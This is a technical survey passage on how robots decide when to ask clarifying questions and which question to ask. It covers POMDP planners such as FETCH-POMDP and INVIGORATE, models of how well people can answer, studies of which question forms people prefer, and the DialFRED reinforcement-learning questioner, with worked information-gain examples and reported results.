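Some evidence from real robots supports planning ahead, though the clearest comparison here involves looking rather than asking questions. In *Robotic manipulation of multiple objects as a POMDP* (2014), a robot had to move dirty cups to a dishwasher when some cups hid others. When it planned three steps ahead, it would lift a cup to see whether the one behind was dirty. Planning earned a higher average reward than a simple greedy method in all four test scenes, with five runs per scene.

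Planning further ahead takes more computation. With ten possible yes/no questions, a robot has 20 question-and-answer pairs to consider one step ahead, 400 sequences of pairs two steps ahead and 8,000 three steps ahead. Every system below therefore simplifies the problem, which affects when it asks a question.

### Interrupting a guided tour

A robot that learns about a building from a guide has to decide when to ask a question as well as what to ask. In *Information-Theoretic Dialog to Improve Spatial-Semantic Representations*, Hemachandra and Walter used a robotic wheelchair that at each time step either follows the guide or stops to ask a yes/no question. When the guide says "The lounge is down the hallway", the robot may not have seen the lounge yet, so asking immediately could achieve little. It can wait until it passes a likely room and then ask "Is the lounge near me?" It can also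 ask about places out of sight, such as whether the lounge is near the conference room, but the guide then has to picture the layout.

The penalty for a question depends on how recently the robot asked any question and how recently it asked about the same place. Following the guide earns a small fixed bonus, so the robot interrupts only when the gain is fairly large.

The robot chooses actions using a shortcut called QMDP. It keeps several possible maps, scores each action under every map and averages the scores. QMDP normally gives information no value because it assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so the researchers add information gain to the reward.

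They tested the method on two recorded tours of an MIT building, with six descriptions they deliberately placed where the meaning was unclear. The robot asked 18 questions. Accuracy was measured as the overlap between the places the robot thought a description referred to and the true one. Averaged over the six descriptions, it was about 30% with no questions, 46% with the same number of random questions and 81% with the chosen ones. The comparison with random questions is more telling because it shows that the choice of question mattered, not just the extra information.

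Results were worse for "The lounge is in front of us", where entropy fell from 1.20 to 0.25 but accuracy reached only 43.8%. Low entropy therefore did not mean an accurate map, although the robot may have had the lounge in roughly the right place, because the accuracy score also penalises badly drawn room boundaries.

The test could not show whether the interruptions were worth making, because the researchers ran the algorithm on the recordings while a person supplied answers, and no guide had to stop. The robot also assumes that it will learn nothing about the description by following the guide. In a real tour, the next doorway might be the lounge, so the robot will sometimes ask a question it could have answered by continuing to follow.

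### FETCH-POMDP: asking only when unsure

Tellex's later group at Brown University put questions and physical actions into a single POMDP.

Whitney, Rosen and colleagues describe a model called FETCH-POMDP in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*. Eric Rosen said in Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) that a question "just takes up time" when the robot is already certain.

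The robot, a two-armed Baxter, stands behind a table of known objects. It can hand over an item, point at one and ask "this one?", or wait a moment for more speech or a clearer gesture. It earns 10 points for handing over the right item and loses 12.5 for a wrong one, 6 for asking a question and 1 for waiting. The researchers based these values on how many seconds each action takes, then tuned them in simulation and a small pilot study.

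These numbers determine how sure the robot must be to act without asking. Suppose it has narrowed a request down to two spoons, each equally likely. Handing one over scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12.5 = −1.25 points on average. Asking subtracts 6 points but almost always leads to the right spoon, for a total of about 4. Ignoring waiting, the two options score the same when the likelier spoon has a probability of about 0.73.

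The state also records the item the robot last asked about. If the person asked for a marker and says "no" when the robot points at one of two markers, the belief shifts to the other one without any special rule. To keep up with a conversation, the planner looks only two actions ahead and samples ten possible observations for each action. With six items on the table, seven of the thirteen actions keep the interaction going, so the search can still have up to 4,900 branches.

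Sixteen people each made 54 requests, divided equally among a robot that never asked questions, one that always asked at least once and kept asking until it was 95% confident, and FETCH-POMDP. The table held two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. For half of the participants, identical items lay far apart, so pointing worked well. For the others, identical items lay 15 cm apart and the person stood further back.

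| Layout | Compared with never asking | Compared with always asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 11.1% more accurate; 0.59 s slower, not significant | 1.05 s faster; no significant difference in accuracy |
| Unambiguous | no significant difference | 3.28 s faster; no significant difference in accuracy |

Over both layouts, FETCH-POMDP took 2.17 seconds (25%) less than always asking, without sacrificing accuracy. The researchers had expected always asking to be the most accurate approach in the ambiguous layout, but its average accuracy was slightly lower than FETCH-POMDP's, though the difference was not significant. They attributed this to speech recognition, which repeatedly turned "yes" into "hand", so each extra question was another chance to mishear. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that extra questions can reduce accuracy as well as try the person's patience.

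Never asking also caused delays. Even in the easy layout, the silent robot was sometimes unsure and could only wait, while the person did not realise it needed anything.

### Asking about objects and uncovering them

FETCH-POMDP has a complete list of the objects on the table and their locations. When objects are in a pile, the robot may not have seen the target at all, and it may then have to choose between asking a question and taking a physical action to find out more. Mavridis and Dong (2012), in *To ask or to sense?*, had already framed this as a problem of planning speech together with sensing and movement.

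The robot in *INVIGORATE* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) works in cluttered scenes. It can ask "Do you mean the cup on top?", remove whatever blocks an object and then retrieve it, or clear away the visible objects if it believes none of them is the target. The last option gives the robot something useful to do when the target is not among its candidates.

Neural networks detect the objects, match them to the instruction, identify which ones block others and write the questions. The POMDP treats their outputs as noisy observations and combines them over time. It has learned from data how often high and low matching scores are right, so it depends less on any one image.

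The robot loses 2 points for asking a question and 10 for a wrong grasp, so a question that would identify the right object is worth asking when the chance of a wrong grasp is above 20%. When several objects seem to fit the words, the robot can't tell whether any of them would do or the person has one in mind. The researchers encourage it to ask by reducing the reward for grasping. With two fitting objects, taking either scores −5. The planner looks up to three questions ahead and assumes plain yes or no answers. If the person adds "the left one", the robot uses those words afterwards to match the objects again.

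Ten participants chose and described targets in ten cluttered scenes, giving 100 test cases. The full system retrieved the right object in 83% of them, compared with 68% for neural networks that acted on their best guess. It asked an average of 0.65 questions per case. Without the ability to ask, its success rate fell by about 17 percentage points, mostly because it grasped the wrong objects. The neural networks failed in nearly every case where the target was hidden or undetected at the start, because they always picked something visible.

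The value of looking several questions ahead is less clear. Zhang and colleagues replaced the search with a rule that makes the robot ask whenever several grasps have similar expected rewards, which they describe as close to planning one step ahead. After 200 trials, the robot had asked slightly more questions and failed less often with the full search than with the rule. But the researchers write that the trials did not show "some significant difference", presumably in total reward. I think planning helped a little in these scenes, where the robot seldom needed more than one question.

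An experimenter answered the robot's questions and removed objects by hand when a grasp slipped, so the 83% figure measures how well the robot chose more than how well it handled clutter unaided. Some failures came from overconfident perception. For example, when the robot was asked for a "remote" and could see a white one clearly but a black one only in part, it took the white one without asking.

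### Later systems: some ask and some only look

Asking is one option among others in several recent systems. The robot in *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (2023) watches someone carry out a task and infers both their goal and their current action. It can ask about a particular action or suggest the next step without asking, though the suggestion may be wrong.

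Lu and colleagues, from the same laboratory as INVIGORATE, limit the robot to one question to keep the interaction fast, so it plans less far ahead than INVIGORATE does. In one test, the robot combined speech and pointing, gave two bottles probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41, and asked a question. Allowing questions raised the rate of successful plans from 83.3% to 91.7%. With eight tasks repeated three times each, that is 22 successes instead of 20, too small a difference to conclude much about the value of asking.

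By contrast, *LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026), a recent object-search system from Tellex's group, gives the robot no action for asking. The robot can only move, look or declare that it has found the target. It keeps a belief about which object the person means and where that object is, and updates this belief from language, gesture and vision. Its average success rate in simulation was 89%. Looking more makes sense when the object may be behind a wall, but it won't help the robot choose between two identical mugs that fit the words and the gesture equally well.

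*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) adds refusal as a third option alongside asking and acting. It calibrates a language model's answers to estimate the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then uses a table of penalties to choose the action. The penalty is 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction, 20 for carrying out an unsafe one, and 1 for asking an unnecessary question. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is ambiguous, the robot acts when it is more than 5/6 sure that the instruction is clear. If the doubt is about safety, it must be more than 18/19 sure.

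On household instructions, the system's average cost per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs, and an unguarded agent. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. It needed eleven model outputs per decision, compared with one for a direct prompt, and the tests used text descriptions with no physical robot. Still, stating the costs in the prompt left the average at 0.57 or higher, which is a reason to compute the decision outside the language model.

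### Where the costs come from

All of these decisions depend on numbers that someone chose. Halving the cost of a question in FETCH-POMDP from 6 to 3 would raise the break-even probability for the two spoons from 0.73 to 0.87, so the robot would ask more often with the same belief. Derner describes the costs as preferences that an operator sets, and tests ten other tables. In *Information Theoretic Question Asking to Improve Spatial Semantic Representations*, an earlier account of the guided-tour robot, Hemachandra, Walter and Teller set the weights by hand and suggest learning them from people's preferences in trials. Reinforcement learning also requires such a choice, since a questioner trained on DialFRED needs a penalty for asking.

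A fixed penalty per question is probably also too simple. A third question in a row is more irritating than the first, and any question is more disruptive when the person is on the phone. The tour robot accounts for recent questions, but with weights that nobody checked against real guides. INVIGORATE asks at most three questions, on the assumption that more would annoy people, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

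The small range of questions matters just as much. FETCH-POMDP can only point and ask "this one?" To be certain which of six identical bowls a person wants, it would have to ask 3.3 questions on average and would lose 20 points, twice the reward for picking the right bowl. Asking "Which one?" might identify the bowl with one question, but the planner would have to predict every way a person might describe a bowl, and each additional possible answer adds a branch at every step of the search.

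## Choosing a question that the person can answer

Someone who has just come in from the garden may not know where the blue mug is. A robot that asks them "Where is it?" interrupts them and hears only "I don't remember." A question score that assumes complete, truthful answers does not account for this.

Answerability means whether, and how easily, the person asked can give a correct and usable answer. It depends on who is asked and when, as well as on the question. For example, someone who put a mug on the table a minute ago can say where it is, but someone who has been out in the garden may know only that it is blue.

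More specific questions often yield less information. The person can answer a narrow question like "Is it this one?" with a nod, but the answer gives the robot at most one bit. "Which mug do you mean?" could yield all 1.846 bits, but the person has to work out which detail the robot is missing. Narrow questions can also be hard to answer. Most people couldn't answer "Does it hold 350 ml?" about their own mugs.

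The robot also has to understand the reply. In the FETCH-POMDP trials, many people described items by position, as in "the spoon to the left of the bowl", but the robot's language model ignored such phrases. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robot Knows the Right Question to Ask When It's Confused*, many of them believed the robot had understood, perhaps because its follow-up questions led to the right item anyway. People may therefore keep giving answers that the robot cannot use.

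### What forgetting does to the score

Suppose that the person fails to remember the mug's place half the time, whichever mug they want, and otherwise answers correctly. The answer model for "Where is it?" is then:

| Mug wanted | "Counter" | "Table" | "Sink" | "I don't remember" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

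Weighting each row by the robot's belief gives probabilities of 0.20 for "counter", 0.25 for "table", 0.05 for "sink" and 0.50 for "I don't remember". The entropy of these replies, *H*(*Y*), is 1.680 bits. Even if the robot knew which mug the person wanted, it couldn't predict whether they would remember, so *H*(*Y* | *G*) is 1 bit. The gain is the difference, 0.680 bits. This is half of the original 1.361 bits because the robot learns nothing half the time.

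Now suppose that people name the wrong colour 2% of the time. "Red" and "blue" still have a probability of 0.5 each, so *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. For any particular mug, the reply is right with probability 0.98, so *H*(*Y* | *G*) is 0.141 bits. The colour question therefore provides 0.859 bits of information, which is now more than the question about place provides.

Whether it also beats the yes/no questions depends on how well people answer those. If they never made a mistake, "Is it A?" would still bring 0.971 bits and "Is it small?" 0.881, both more than colour. With the same 2% error rate for every question except the one about place, colour comes first:

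| Question | Gain with perfect answers | Gain with these errors |
|---|---|---|
| "Which colour is it?" | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| "Is it A?" | 0.971 | 0.832 |
| "Is it small?" | 0.881 | 0.749 |
| "Is it B?" | 0.881 | 0.749 |
| "Where is it?" | 1.361 | 0.680 |

The expected value of information changes in a similar way. If the robot asks one question and then fetches the most likely mug, it now fetches the right one with probability 0.60 after asking about place, down from 0.80. After asking about colour, the probability is 0.69, only slightly lower than before.

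Allowing for errors also changes the robot's belief after an answer. "Blue" used to rule out the red mugs, but now it leaves B with a probability of 0.588, C with 0.392, A with 0.016 and D with 0.004. If the person then says that the mug is on the counter, the robot can conclude that they misspoke about the colour. A robot that had ruled out A would have no mug left that fitted both answers.

This calculation assumes that the person is equally likely to forget whichever mug they want. Suppose instead that they have been sitting at the table, and remember every mug on it but none anywhere else. They still forget half the time on average, because A and D together have a probability of 0.5. But "I don't remember" now means that they want A or D, so the question provides a full bit and is ahead of colour again. The robot therefore needs a rate of forgetting for each candidate goal, not just an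 average.

### Estimating an answer model from people

The rates above are invented. A robot can't derive real ones from its belief or its camera images, so someone has to measure them by showing people a scene, having them choose a mug, asking the question and counting the replies.

Estimating how often people answer wrongly requires many answers. If 50 people name the colour of a mug and nobody gets it wrong, the true error rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 2% requires about 150 answers without a mistake. The rates would also differ between someone looking at the mugs and someone upstairs, so the robot may need several answer models. An oracle is little help in estimating these rates because it doesn't reproduce human mistakes, such as forgetting where the mug is, although DialFRED does allow for questions that have no useful answer.

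An error rate does not show whether the same error will recur when the robot repeats a question. If the robot misheard a word, it may well catch it the second time, but a person who has forgotten where the mug is will still have forgotten ten seconds later. A planner usually treats each reply as independent evidence, so it counts asking the forgetful person twice as two separate chances to find out. An answer model that does not distinguish forgetting from mishearing will make the robot repeat a question when only a different one would help.

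### Attribute questions for a robot arm

FETCH-POMDP could only point at an object and ask about it, which kept its planning manageable. The robot arm in *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (Yang, Lou and Choi, 2022) can ask broader questions that still have few possible answers. It can ask about colour or location, and it lists the values it sees: "What is the color of your target, red or yellow?" It can also point at the most likely object and ask about that one, or grasp it.

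Because the question suggests its own answers, the planner only has to consider colour or location words. If the person gives a longer reply, the robot matches the objects again using the new description. Planning takes about 33 milliseconds on average, compared with four seconds for FETCH-POMDP in the same test.

The rewards are 1 for grasping the right object, −1 for a wrong one, −0.1 for an attribute question and −0.3 for pointing, which takes longer because the arm has to move. For a single question before grasping, an attribute question is therefore worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points, while pointing has to raise it by more than 15.

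Yang and colleagues trained one part of the answer model, the colour predictor, on words from human descriptions of objects in photographs. If it gives a mug 0.7 for red and 0.3 for orange, the planner uses a 70% probability that the person will say "red". This is a sensible estimate of how people name colours, but it doesn't allow for the answer "I don't remember". For location, a formula compares each object's position with nine regions of the camera image, which ignores the possibility that the person is across the table and their left is the robot's right. For pointing, the researchers assumed that people answer truthfully 99% of the time.

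The robot was tested with 70 ambiguous requests, each in a scene with eight to ten household objects. One comparison system, INGRESS-POMDP, works like FETCH-POMDP but describes objects instead of only pointing at them.

| Method | Right object, out of 70 | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 32 | 0 |
| Generated description of the likeliest object, answered yes or no | 52 | 3.84 |
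| Random choice among attribute and pointing questions | 55 | 3.74 |
| FETCH-POMDP | 57 | 3.20 |
| INGRESS-POMDP | 60 | 2.69 |
| Planned attribute and pointing questions | 64 | 2.03 |

The new system beat INGRESS-POMDP by only four trials, but it also came first in a test on about 1,500 photographs, where it found the target 92.7% of the time, compared with about 87% for each of the two older planners. It needed the fewest questions in both tests.

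The random method chose questions without regard to what they would reveal, yet it found 55 of the 70 targets, 23 more than the system that never asked. Much of the benefit seems to come from having simple questions available, and planning seems mainly to save the person's time. The generated descriptions did slightly worse than random choice. Yang and colleagues attribute this to poor captions of unfamiliar objects, and a question with wrong details is hard to answer.

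Participants were told to reply as consistently as possible, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who forget or change their minds. It does show that a robot can make a broad question manageable by offering the answers it predicts.

### Using ease to break ties

Terashima and colleagues asked 1,200 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site for the ranking that their method uses to break ties between equally informative attributes. Each looked at a picture of an object, closed it, and then ranked the object's attributes by how memorable and useful for identification they were. Lower average ranks are better:

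| Attribute | Books | Cups | Soft toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.59 | 2.60 | none |
| Colour | 2.69 | 1.45 | 2.25 |
| Illustration | 2.80 | 2.03 | 2.54 |
| Shape | 4.10 | 2.05 | 2.06 |
| Material | 4.67 | 3.19 | 2.95 |
| Size | 5.60 | 4.51 | 4.71 |

For the four mugs, the ranking for cups breaks the tie between colour and size, since colour comes first and size last. If the mugs are equally likely to be the one meant, a question about place would give 1.5 bits of information, but the method leaves it out because place is not one of its six attributes.

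If the robot considers ease of answering only to break ties, it can't choose an easier question that gives less information. Suppose the four mugs came in three sizes, with two small, one medium and one large, while colour still divided them evenly. Asking about size would now give 1.5 bits, so the robot would choose that question, although people find size the hardest of the six to remember. If more than a third of people couldn't answer, whichever mug they wanted, colour would be the better question. An answer model would account for this, but the tie-break wouldn't apply because the two questions aren't tied.

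In their main test, Terashima and colleagues used their 120 campus scenes to compare three ways of writing a question. The vision-language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote all the questions. It wrote freely in one condition, chose a single attribute to ask about in another, and was given the attribute and its values by the new method in the third. Participants saw the image, answered all three questions and ranked them from easiest to hardest. The model then tried to find the target from each answer, and succeeded if its box overlapped the correct one by at least 80%.

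| Who chose the content of the question | Target identified | Average ease rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, without restrictions | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model, limited to one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, then the ranking | 88.5% | 1.36 |

In the first two rows, people found the model's one-attribute questions easier than its unrestricted ones, but answers to the one-attribute questions identified the target less often. In one scene with stuffed animals, the model was supposed to ask about a single attribute but instead listed the animals as the koala, the white character, the hedgehog or the brown dog. The new method asked whether the person wanted the gray, white or brown one.

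The contribution of the ranking itself is harder to determine. No condition used information gain with random tie-breaks, so information gain could account for most of the lead behind the 88.5% result. The wording of the questions also differed. For one shelf of books, both the restricted model and the new method asked about colour, but only the new method named the options, by asking "the red, orange or white one?" The list may have made the question easier for the person to answer and the answer easier for the model to match.

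The test conditions also favoured the method. The researchers chose scenes in which one well-chosen attribute could identify the target, allowed only one question and assumed perfect detection. People answered while looking at the image, so the experiment did not test whether memorable attributes lead to better answers from memory. The researchers plan to try the method on a real robot with follow-up questions. For now, the results support asking short questions about a visible feature more than they support any exact order of attributes.

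### What people ask and what they prefer

Robots can also copy the questions people ask. Gervits and colleagues took the 12 most frequent question types from their spacecraft dialogues and built a decision network, a probabilistic model that links what an agent knows to the value of each action it could take. Nine of the types used words like "what" or "where", and the other three were yes/no questions about colour or position.

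The program first finds the smallest set of properties that distinguishes every object from the others. For the mugs, colour and size are enough. It then scores each question about those properties, either by how often people had asked it or by the entropy of the property, and sets the score to zero once the answer is known.

In simulation, both versions needed 1.75 questions per instruction in the spacecraft, close to the human average of 1.72. A program that picked at random among questions about unknown properties needed 2.75. In randomly generated worlds, the version based on human habits needed slightly more questions than the entropy version, with 1.91 compared to 1.80 when three properties varied and 1.96 compared to 1.85 when seven did.

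That is a small drawback if familiar questions are easier to answer, but the simulation couldn't show whether they are, because an oracle answered every question correctly, including those a person might have struggled with. The kinds of questions people ask also vary with the task. Gervits and colleagues cite an earlier study of people learning a task in which 81% of the questions were yes/no questions, compared with 15% of all messages in the spacecraft.

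People may want a robot to ask different questions from the ones they would ask themselves. Williams and Scheutz, in *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, cite an online experiment as evidence that people prefer a robot to list options even when a yes/no question would be more efficient. Marge and Rudnicky (2015), in *Miscommunication Recovery in Physically Situated Dialogue*, asked 30 people to write what a virtual search-and-rescue robot should say next after they watched it receive commands such as "Move to the table."

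When exactly two objects fit the command, a yes/no question about one of them identifies the target as surely as a question listing both, and it is shorter. Marge and Rudnicky therefore expected yes/no questions to be more common, but 74% of the 285 responses offered options and only 14% were yes/no questions. Marge and Rudnicky suggest that people were being cautious.

This is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems, because the participants wrote questions for the robot and never had to answer any. The list category also included questions about a particular property, such as colour, and the instructions ruled out questions like "Which one?" that would need a follow-up.

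Williams and Scheutz tested the preference more directly and found that it falls sharply as the number of options grows. They asked 30 people to imagine telling a robot to pick up a mug, with several mugs of different colours on a table. Given a choice between a full list and "Which mug would you like?", 70% preferred the list for two mugs, but only 20% for three and 13% for four. The wording may have exaggerated the drop, because every list repeated "mug" and "or" between the items.

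In a second experiment, 182 people chose the best question to ask a friend who needed a bottle, marker or mug. With two candidates, 55% chose a question that named both. With three or four, at least three-quarters chose a question about colour over "Which one do you need?" Every object had its own colour, so both questions could identify the target equally well, but the colour question makes clear which detail the friend should give.

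This result is compatible with the success of "the red, orange or white one?" in Terashima and colleagues' test if people dislike long descriptions more than they dislike short lists. That question lists three colours, not three complete objects, and the other questions in the test were either long or left out the options.

Colour works well in all these studies. In Marge and Rudnicky's study, 59% of the details people used to tell objects apart were colour or size, and colour was almost twice as common as size. Only 1% referred to what the robot had already visited. If a robot records its route perfectly, the answer to "the one I passed earlier?" may be highly informative, but the person would have to remember the route too in order to give it.

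### Giving the person enough context

A person who hasn't been following the robot may misunderstand even a simple question. Somebody called in from the next room doesn't know which mugs the robot has found or why it can't choose between them. The robot can describe its surroundings, give its best guess, say how unsure it is, or explain what its sensors can detect. It might say, "I'm at the kitchen table and I can see two blue mugs. I think you want the small one, but I'm not sure. Is that right?"

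People who are not supervising a robot answer more accurately when it supplies a suitable mix of such details, whether it is asking about the shape of a block or its own position in a building. In the mug scene, if a sentence of context cut wrong replies to "Is it A?" from 10% to 2%, the gain from the same question would rise from 0.51 to 0.83 bits. That is a larger improvement than the robot could get by switching between the colour question and any of the yes/no questions in the table of errors.

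Context takes time to say, though, and if the robot states a guess, a hesitant person could just go along with it. When the person is looking straight at the mugs, the robot can probably give them all the context they need by pointing.

### Matching the form to the situation

The best form depends on what remains uncertain and on what the person knows:

| Form | A good choice when | A poor choice when |
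|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, perhaps with pointing | one candidate stands out, or the last few look alike | many candidates are about equally likely |
| Attribute | a feature that the person knows divides the candidates well | the feature is hard to remember or judge |
| List of options | two candidates remain, or a feature has only a few values | the list is long or may be incomplete |
| Open | the target may be missing from the robot's list | the robot can't interpret a free description |
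| Request to rephrase | the robot probably misheard | it heard every word and several objects fit |

Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 0.7 and the other three mugs 0.1 each. If the person always answers correctly, "Is it A?" gives 0.881 bits of information and the colour question gives 0.722, so the narrow question is easier to answer and more informative. If the four mugs are equally likely, the colour question is more informative, giving 1 bit compared with 0.811 for "Is it A?" A robot can also switch between types of question during a dialogue. Yang and colleagues' robot arm typically asked about attributes to rule out most of the objects, then pointed at one of those left.

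When a robot may have overlooked something, it should ask open questions more often than their information gain alone would justify. If the person wants the small blue mug hidden behind the kettle, they can say so when the robot asks, "Which mug do you mean?" If the robot instead lists the four mugs it can see, the person may settle for the wrong one, unless the list ends with "or another one?"

The right form of question may differ between two people in the same kitchen. Williams and Scheutz suggest modelling individual preferences, and a robot could model each person's memory in the same way. It could start from the replies of many people and adjust as it gets to know one of them. If it counted the assumed 50% rate of forgetting as ten earlier replies, three more replies of "I don't remember" would raise the rate to 8 in 13. The gain from asking where the mug is would then fall from 0.68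 to 0.52 bits, giving the robot one more reason to ask this person about colour.

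## A questioner trained by reinforcement learning: DialFRED

The robots described so far mostly calculated what to ask, using a belief, an answer model and usually a set of costs. A robot can also learn what to ask through reinforcement learning. It tries questions on many practice tasks, scores the results, and gradually asks more of the questions that led to good ones. *DialFRED* (2022), by Xiaofeng Gao and colleagues at UCLA and Amazon, applied this method to household tasks.

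DialFRED divides the agent into a questioner, which decides whether and what to ask, and a performer, which chooses physical actions based on the instruction, the camera images and any answers.

### Short tasks and the questions people chose

DialFRED extends ALFRED, an older benchmark of written instructions for chores in simulated rooms. ALFRED had only seven kinds of overall goal and eight kinds of step, and the steps followed a nearly fixed order. Cooling an object, for example, always meant opening the fridge, putting the object in, closing the door, opening it again and taking the object out. Models could do well by recognising the type of chore and ignoring the step-by-step instructions, so they had little reason to ask questions.

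The researchers split some steps and joined others to make 25 task types. For example, they also made separate tasks from the steps of cleaning a pot: putting it in the sink, turning on the tap and turning off the tap. They shortened many instructions, so that "go to the microwave and open the microwave" became "Open the microwave." A robot already facing the microwave only has to open the door, but one across the room has to find the microwave first.

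The benchmark has 34,253 training tasks. For validation, it has 1,296 "seen" tasks in rooms that also appear in training and 1,363 "unseen" tasks in new rooms. Each task is a small part of a chore, such as "Grab the fork", so the success rates below are for single steps and would be lower for whole chores.

To find out what people would ask, the researchers hired annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each annotator read an instruction and watched a ten-second clip of the room just before the task. They then picked a question they thought would help from a list built from the nouns in the instruction, or typed their own. Next they watched an expert do the task, answered their own question and said whether the question had been necessary. Two annotators did this for each of 29,376 tasks, and the dataset contains about 53,000 of their questions and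 answers.

The listed questions came in three types:

| Type | Question | Oracle's answer | Annotator's answer | Share of annotators' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | "Where is the fork?" | "The fork is behind you on the countertop." | "It is on the kitchen island behind you." | 72% |
| Appearance | "What does the knife look like?" | "The knife is silver and made of metal." | "It is long and silver with a blade." | 22% |
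| Direction | "Which direction should I turn to?" | "You should turn right." | "Turn right and you will see the microwave." | 6% |

Two annotators looking at the same task often chose different questions. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.13. If the researchers calculated it over the three question types, the shares in the table imply that two annotators picked the same type about 63% of the time, compared with 57% by chance.

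The annotators may have been careful and still disagreed, because different questions can be equally useful. When the fork is on a counter behind the robot, for example, asking where it is and asking which way to turn may help equally. A questioner that copied one annotator perfectly would still often disagree with the other, so matching human choices is a poor test of a question, and it is better to test whether the robot succeeds after asking it.

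Each person answered their own questions and had just watched the solution, so they were unlikely to misunderstand a question or forget where an object was. The data is therefore better evidence of what people think a robot should ask than of what they could answer in their own kitchens.

### What the robot can find out from the oracle

An oracle answered the questions in the experiments. For location questions, it worked out the object's direction from the robot and named the surface or container holding the object. For appearance questions, it took the material from the simulator's records and the colour from the image's pixels. For direction questions, it compared the robot's starting position with the expert's final position.

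The direction answer is therefore a hint taken from a finished solution. Someone who wants a mug knows which one they mean but may not know which way the robot has to turn to reach it. DialFRED mixes questions about what the person wants with requests for help reaching it, and its success rates do not separate the two.

In the four-mug example, the oracle's answers sometimes can't identify the right mug. Suppose the person wants C, the large blue mug on the table. If the robot asks "What does the mug look like?", the oracle would answer that it is blue and perhaps ceramic. That leaves both B and C, because the oracle never mentions size. If the robot asks "Where is the mug?", the oracle would answer that it is on the table and give its direction, which helps only if B and C are on different sides of the robot. If they are together, no question the robot can ask will distinguish them.

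DialFRED's fixed question templates make learning much easier because the robot has only a few choices to try. ELBA, a later agent trained on human dialogues, reuses the same templates.

### How the questioner works and learns

For the instruction "Grab the fork", the DialFRED questioner works as follows:

1. An encoder, here a type of neural network that reads text in sequence, turns the instruction into a series of vectors, one for each word.
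2. A decoder combines the encoder's final state with a summary of the current camera image. It can also look back at the instruction and give more weight to particular words, such as "fork".
3. The decoder produces a first token, which stands for location, appearance, direction or "none". If the token is "none", the robot asks nothing.
4. Otherwise it produces a second token for the object. A template turns "location" and "fork" into "Where is the fork?"
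5. The oracle answers, and the performer receives the question and answer along with the instruction.
6. The performer takes five steps, after which the questioner may ask again.

The performer is a transformer network that predicts the next action from all the words, images and actions so far. DialFRED first trains it to imitate expert demonstrations accompanied by many combinations of questions and answers, then leaves it unchanged while the questioner learns.

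The questioner learned in two stages. In the first, it practised predicting the annotators' choices on the training tasks, which gave it a reasonable starting point. In the second, it asked its own questions and received rewards according to what happened:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot completes the task | 1.0 |
| The robot takes a step | −0.01 |
| The robot asks a question | −0.05 |
| The robot asks a question that the oracle cannot answer | −0.1 |

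A question about the appearance of an object unrelated to the task is an example of the last kind. During this stage, one part of the system estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. When a question leads to more reward than expected, training makes the questioner more likely to ask it in similar situations.

The rewards determine when a question is worth asking, much as they did in FETCH-POMDP. If the number of steps stays the same, a question is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. A question that saves more than five steps is also worthwhile, even if it doesn't raise the chance of success. Since an attempt can last up to 1,000 steps, with step penalties totaling −10, much of a question's benefit might come just from shortening attempts that fail anyway.

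This questioner learns the value of a question from what the performer does with the answer, without listing candidate goals or calculating entropy. Expected information gain doesn't account for how the performer uses the answer. If the performer ignored colour words, for example, appearance questions would bring no extra reward, and the questioner would learn to stop asking them, however much information the answers contained.

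DialFRED's questioner learns a policy suited to one performer, one oracle and one set of penalties. FETCH-POMDP can plan again with a new penalty when the person is on the phone, but DialFRED's questioner would need more training. Some later systems use a language model to write the rewards during training, so that each question gets its own assessment.

### Success in unfamiliar rooms

The main DialFRED results come from the 1,363 tasks in unseen rooms. The last column below applies the training price by subtracting five points for each question, and ignores the penalty for steps:

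| How the robot gets answers | Success rate (%) | Questions per task | Success minus cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks nothing | 18.3 | 0 | 18.3 |
| It receives every available answer at the start | 32.0 | 3.24 | 15.8 |
| It asks at random | 27.9 | 0.81 | 23.9 |
| It asks at random when the performer hesitates | 29.5 | 0.52 | 26.9 |
| The learned questioner may ask at the start | 32.7 | 0.37 | 30.9 |
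| The learned questioner may ask every five steps | 33.6 | 0.71 | 30.1 |

The performer counts as hesitating if the probabilities of its two likeliest actions ever come within 0.5 of each other.

With 1,363 tasks, a success rate of about one third has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The learned questioner beat the silent robot by 15.3 points, about nine times the standard error of the difference, so answers clearly helped. Its lead over the robot that received every answer was only 1.6 points, or 22 tasks. If the two results were independent, that difference would have a standard error of 1.8 points, so chance could easily explain it.

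Both methods faced the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more sensitive. A lead of 22 tasks would be statistically significant if the two methods had different outcomes on fewer than about 126 tasks, but the researchers report only the totals. Training the questioner again would also give a somewhat different score. Even the method that asks at random has a success rate of 27.9% in one table and 28.4% in another.

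The learned questioner reached about the same success rate as the robot that received every answer, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Asking fewer questions makes a large difference if each one is penalized as it was in training. The robot that receives every answer then scores worse than one that asks nothing, while both versions of the learned questioner score well above the other methods.

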